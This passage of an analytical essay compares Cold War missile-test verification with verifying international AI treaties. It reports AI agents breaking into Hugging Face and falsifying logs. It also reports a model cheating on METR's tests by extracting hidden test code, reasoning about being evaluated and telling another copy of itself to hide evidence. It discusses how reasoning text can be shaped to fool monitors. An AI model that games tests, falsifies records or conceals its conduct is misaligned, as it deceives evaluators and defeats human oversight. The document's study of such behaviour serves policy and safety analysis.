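But an outsider cannot observe *u* or *t*. A run at half speed for 150 days would use more than 12 times as much computing as a run at one-fifth speed for 30 days, and some of the chips may be serving customers instead. The electricity supply therefore sets only an upper limit on the computing used. The bomber gap arose partly because US analysts treated a similar limit, the capacity of Soviet factories, as a forecast of production.

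### A test without a flight

Foreign radars can track a missile's flight, but they can't observe an AI developer testing a model inside a data center. The only physical signs outside the building are electricity use and heat, which look much the same when the chips are doing something else. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI development as using thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 5,000 chips need only 7 megawatts, which is little enough to hide among ordinary commercial data centers.

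START I could require both sides to broadcast their test data because the measurements were made on a missile in flight. An AI developer's measurements are made and kept on its own machines, so a ban on encryption would give a rival nothing new to record. A treaty would have to require the developer to hand over its records or let inspectors make their own.

AI tests do sometimes have effects outside the test environment. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were built with OpenAI models and had been taking part in a safety exercise. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A foreign analyst can learn something about what the models can do from such accidents,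 but can't rely on them for regular measurements.

Missile analysts could also check one measurement against another, because a physical law connects a rocket's thrust, weight and fuel flow. No comparable law connects a model's score on a programming test with its ability to plan a cyberattack. Developers have found some regularities, such as the fairly smooth fall in prediction errors within a family of similar models as computing and data increase. But this pattern does not show which abilities a larger model will have, and it depends on training methods that outsiders may not know.

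*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats this as a basic difference from nuclear verification, which uses physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. It argues that AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome in advance, and that methods for tracing what happens inside a model are too immature to provide evidence all experts would accept. The contrast is fair for a missile's range or weight but overstated for its accuracy, which American agencies misjudged for years even though they tracked where the warheads landed.

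A developer that publishes a model's scores chooses which tests to report, how many attempts to allow, and whether to train the model specifically for those tests. Soviet engineers could choose a missile's load and route, but they could not fake its arrival at Kamchatka. Outsiders can avoid relying on a developer's scores by setting their own tasks, but only for models they can use.

Software also changes much faster than missiles, which took years to test and then often stayed in service for more than a decade. METR, an American nonprofit, measures AI models by their "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Seven months later, its lowest estimate for a newer OpenAI model was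 11.3 hours, about four times as long, although METR had changed some of its tasks in between. The estimate of the SS-19's accuracy took about seven years to correct. If an estimate of an AI model took even one year to correct, the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

### Hidden reasoning text

Engineers can use a model's written reasoning to see how it reached a result or where it went wrong, much as missile engineers used telemetry. Several leading developers show customers only a summary of it, partly because a competitor could train its own model on the full text, a form of copying called distillation. Some also send the full text in encrypted form, which a customer's program can return with the next request but cannot read.

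In both cases the outsider sees the result without the measurements behind it, and the developer may have a reason for secrecy unrelated to any treaty. A future AI treaty that required safety tests could therefore revive the SALT II argument over what counts as deliberate denial of information. A company that hid its models' reasoning to prevent copying would also hide evidence of how the models had passed the tests.

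The comparison fails in at least two ways. No treaty requires a developer to show anyone this text. Most of it also stays on the developer's machines, where a rival has no signal to intercept, so withholding it is more like keeping data in a capsule than encrypting a broadcast.

A more important difference is that an accelerometer measures the missile, while a model writes its own reasoning text and may leave out what determined its answer. If a developer penalizes suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write harmless-looking text without otherwise changing its behavior. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted it in OpenAI's favor that the company had not trained against the reasoning text. Publishing the text could reduce its value as evidence, because a company would then have a reason to make it presentable.

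AI developers also have more to lose by sharing data than missile builders did. A recording of an SS-18's acceleration would have given an American engineer little help in building an SS-18, but a large collection of reasoning text can help a competitor build a similar model. OpenAI gave METR the raw text under a nondisclosure agreement, which limits that risk. It seems very unlikely to accept a similar arrangement with a Chinese testing body.

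### One model, three results

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a dispute can continue even when the tester has nearly all the data. METR could run the finished model and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire. METR also set the tasks itself and knew what counted as a correct result.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task does not allow. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

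| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure in the table, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, then finds the length at which the curve falls to 50 percent. The curve is a straight line when the logarithm of the odds of success is plotted against the logarithm of task length. If a model completes 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 55 percent of eight-hour tasks, the line reaches 50 percent at about 10 hours. If the tester accepts enough disputed attempts to raise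 the second figure to 70 percent, the line becomes flatter and reaches 50 percent only at about 70 hours. The estimate is then seven times as long, and most of the increase lies beyond the longest task in the test.

Someone who wants to know how much work the model can do within the rules should count cheating as failure, while someone worried about cyberattacks may care more about what it can achieve by any means. But finding the answer to a long task in a hidden file does not show that the model could do the task, so 270 hours is probably far too high. The lowest figure may be somewhat too low, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

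The choice also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. A figure of 270 hours would put it far ahead. METR's highest estimate is about 24 times its lowest, whereas the rival estimates of the SS-19's accuracy differed by less than a factor of two.

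METR still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not significantly beyond the most advanced existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. This was a sensible judgment, but METR was using past progress to interpret an ambiguous test, much as American agencies seem to have used their forecasts to interpret the Soviet tests of 1977. The nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR said that the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned against relying on the evaluation as formal oversight.

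### Tested in another configuration

Moscow had suggested that the SS-25's test load was lighter than its real reentry vehicle. An AI model's performance also depends on its safeguards, the time it has and the tools it can use. A tester who tries only the public version may think the model can't do a task when it is refusing to, which is a good reason to test a version without safeguards.

A developer could also deliberately give the tester a weaker model, and a model, unlike a missile, may respond differently when its instructions look like a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to instruct another running copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

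None of this shows that the model underperformed on purpose. The cheating METR described could only raise its scores. But a model that can tell when it is being tested and sometimes conceals what it has done has two of the abilities it would need to hide what else it can do.

METR considered the misbehavior reassuring for now, because it was fairly obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR said it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Team B's panel on Soviet objectives had reasoned similarly when it treated missing evidence of Soviet weapons as a bad sign. METR has a better basis for its suspicion, because current models have already tried to conceal misbehavior. It also said that deep access to the developer's internal systems could resolve the doubt. Tests before a model's release do not provide such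 access, and a foreign government would have even less.

An outsider can reduce the problem by making tests look like ordinary use and sending them from many unconnected accounts. If the weights are public, the outsider can also train the model briefly on similar tasks. A sudden large improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability.

### What researchers take from arms control

Researchers who study how countries could verify an AI treaty have mostly shifted their focus from public outputs to chips and data centers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied three kinds of nuclear agreement: those that stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, US-Soviet and US-Russian arms limits, and test bans. He found that the strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failure. He concluded that, with enough preparation,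 the main foreseeable problems of verifying rules on AI chips would be no worse than those governments had managed in nuclear arms control.

Baker recommended developing affordable ways to inspect chips without revealing secrets, and setting up a limited system that governments could expand quickly. The INF Treaty's inspections, which came before those of START I, are a good precedent for the second idea.

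The record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few countries tested the strongest systems by trying to cheat. Some earlier systems failed. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in secret facilities while international inspectors concentrated on the ones that governments had declared. A hidden data center would be an obvious way to cheat on an AI treaty too. Baker also expected governments to accept less burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, since they gave AI security a relatively low priority.

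The 2025 working paper proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The comparisons in the middle column are approximate.

| Layer | Cold War or nuclear counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips that record what they run | Instruments on the missile | A government may not trust the chip's manufacturer |
| Devices that copy data passing between chips | Listening stations, but with the tester's consent | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
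| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | The cable beside the bomb in 1988 | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Programs for whistleblowers | Penkovsky | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Interviews by nuclear inspectors | People may lie without getting caught |
| National intelligence | National technical means | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

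Baker and colleagues think that the layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined government could probably evade the technical ones until research has advanced substantially. The margin of error is a problem at the largest sites. If sensors can account for the work of 100,000 chips to within 5 percent, 5,000 chips could be used for something else, which is enough, by the paper's definition, for large-scale AI development.

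They also point out that a cheater would choose the weakest part of the system. Inspectors would have to check that developers had used their chips as declared, that their models had the required properties, that all computing time at known sites was accounted for and that no sites were hidden. If cheating on three of these carried a 90 percent chance of detection and the fourth a 50 percent chance, a cheater would choose the fourth. In Milburn and Watman's argument for SALT II, a cheater had no such choice, because a secret missile program had to escape notice at every stage.

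*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which people look for ways to evade the rules, which is close to what the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence proposed in 1979. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that leaders strongly want an agreement, but notes that the United States might not need one if it could keep its lead through export controls on chips and very strong protection of its models' weights. The assumption matters as much as any technical problem, because a government that expects to stay ahead has less reason to accept inspectors.

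### What a START-style data list might contain

Baker and colleagues say a treaty might require, for example, regular tests for dangerous abilities, disclosure of the computing power used to train models, and a halt to work on models that pose unmanageable risks. The table adapts the kinds of data exchanged under START I to such rules.

| START I | Possible AI equivalent | How the other side might check it |
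|---|---|---|
| Number and location of missiles | Large data centers, with their chips and power supply | Satellites, electricity use, inspections |
| Notice of launches | Notice of large training runs and of a model's release | Records kept by the chips |
| Throw-weight, and the change that makes a missile a new type | Training computing, and the change that makes a model a new one | Comparing declared uses with total capacity |
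| Features that distinguish one missile type from another | A digital fingerprint of the weights | Comparing the tested model with the one in use |
| Tapes of flight tests | Records of agreed safety tests, including failures | Repeating a random sample |
| Interpretive data | Scoring rules, tools, time limits and safeguards | Running the same tests on a model both sides have |

The last row matters most for avoiding a dispute like METR's. If a treaty barred the release of models with a time horizon above 100 hours, releasing GPT-5.6 Sol would violate it if the testers counted cheating as success, but not if they counted cheating as failure or discarded it. An AI treaty would therefore need to define what counts as success before the first test.

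Even false declarations can help a verifier. Baker notes that they force a government to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. Syria, for example, said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms, but shipping documents listed a different purpose.

The list leaves out weights, code and raw reasoning text, because any of them could help a rival copy the model. Complete records of tests on biological or computer weapons could also reveal the methods the tests were meant to detect. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides could jointly secure small groups of computers and run checks there, without either side removing the other's data.

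A list should also depend on what the treaty limits. Baker cites Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, who wrote that telemetry wasn't needed to confirm compliance with the treaty, and that some senators had been determined to include it because it had been important to START I. Test scores would be of little use under an AI treaty that limited only the number of chips.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

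The United States and China have not agreed to exchange any such data. They held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Roytburg. After the visit they announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the talks. The White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

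Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Like the 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches, a channel for sharing these incidents would provide no measurements.

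On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went somewhat further, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent did not propose a joint test, but if both countries tested the same openly published model and compared their results, each could see how the other scored cheating and refusals, and neither would have to reveal a secret model. Such a test would be a modest counterpart to the joint nuclear experiment of 1988.

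China's account of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the United States had not yet published its account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

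Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of such an agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they still have to decide which actions count as major.

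Satellites could at least check the production rate in Brezhnev's promise about the Backfire, but nothing outside a command post shows whether an officer or a program made a decision. An officer who approved every one of the program's recommendations within seconds would also satisfy the wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations in this way.

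In the week of the summit, the United States also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200, an American chip it can buy under license, because it was developing its own chips. American officials can count the chips they license for export, but as China relies more on its own, they will have to estimate its computing capacity from the output of Chinese factories.
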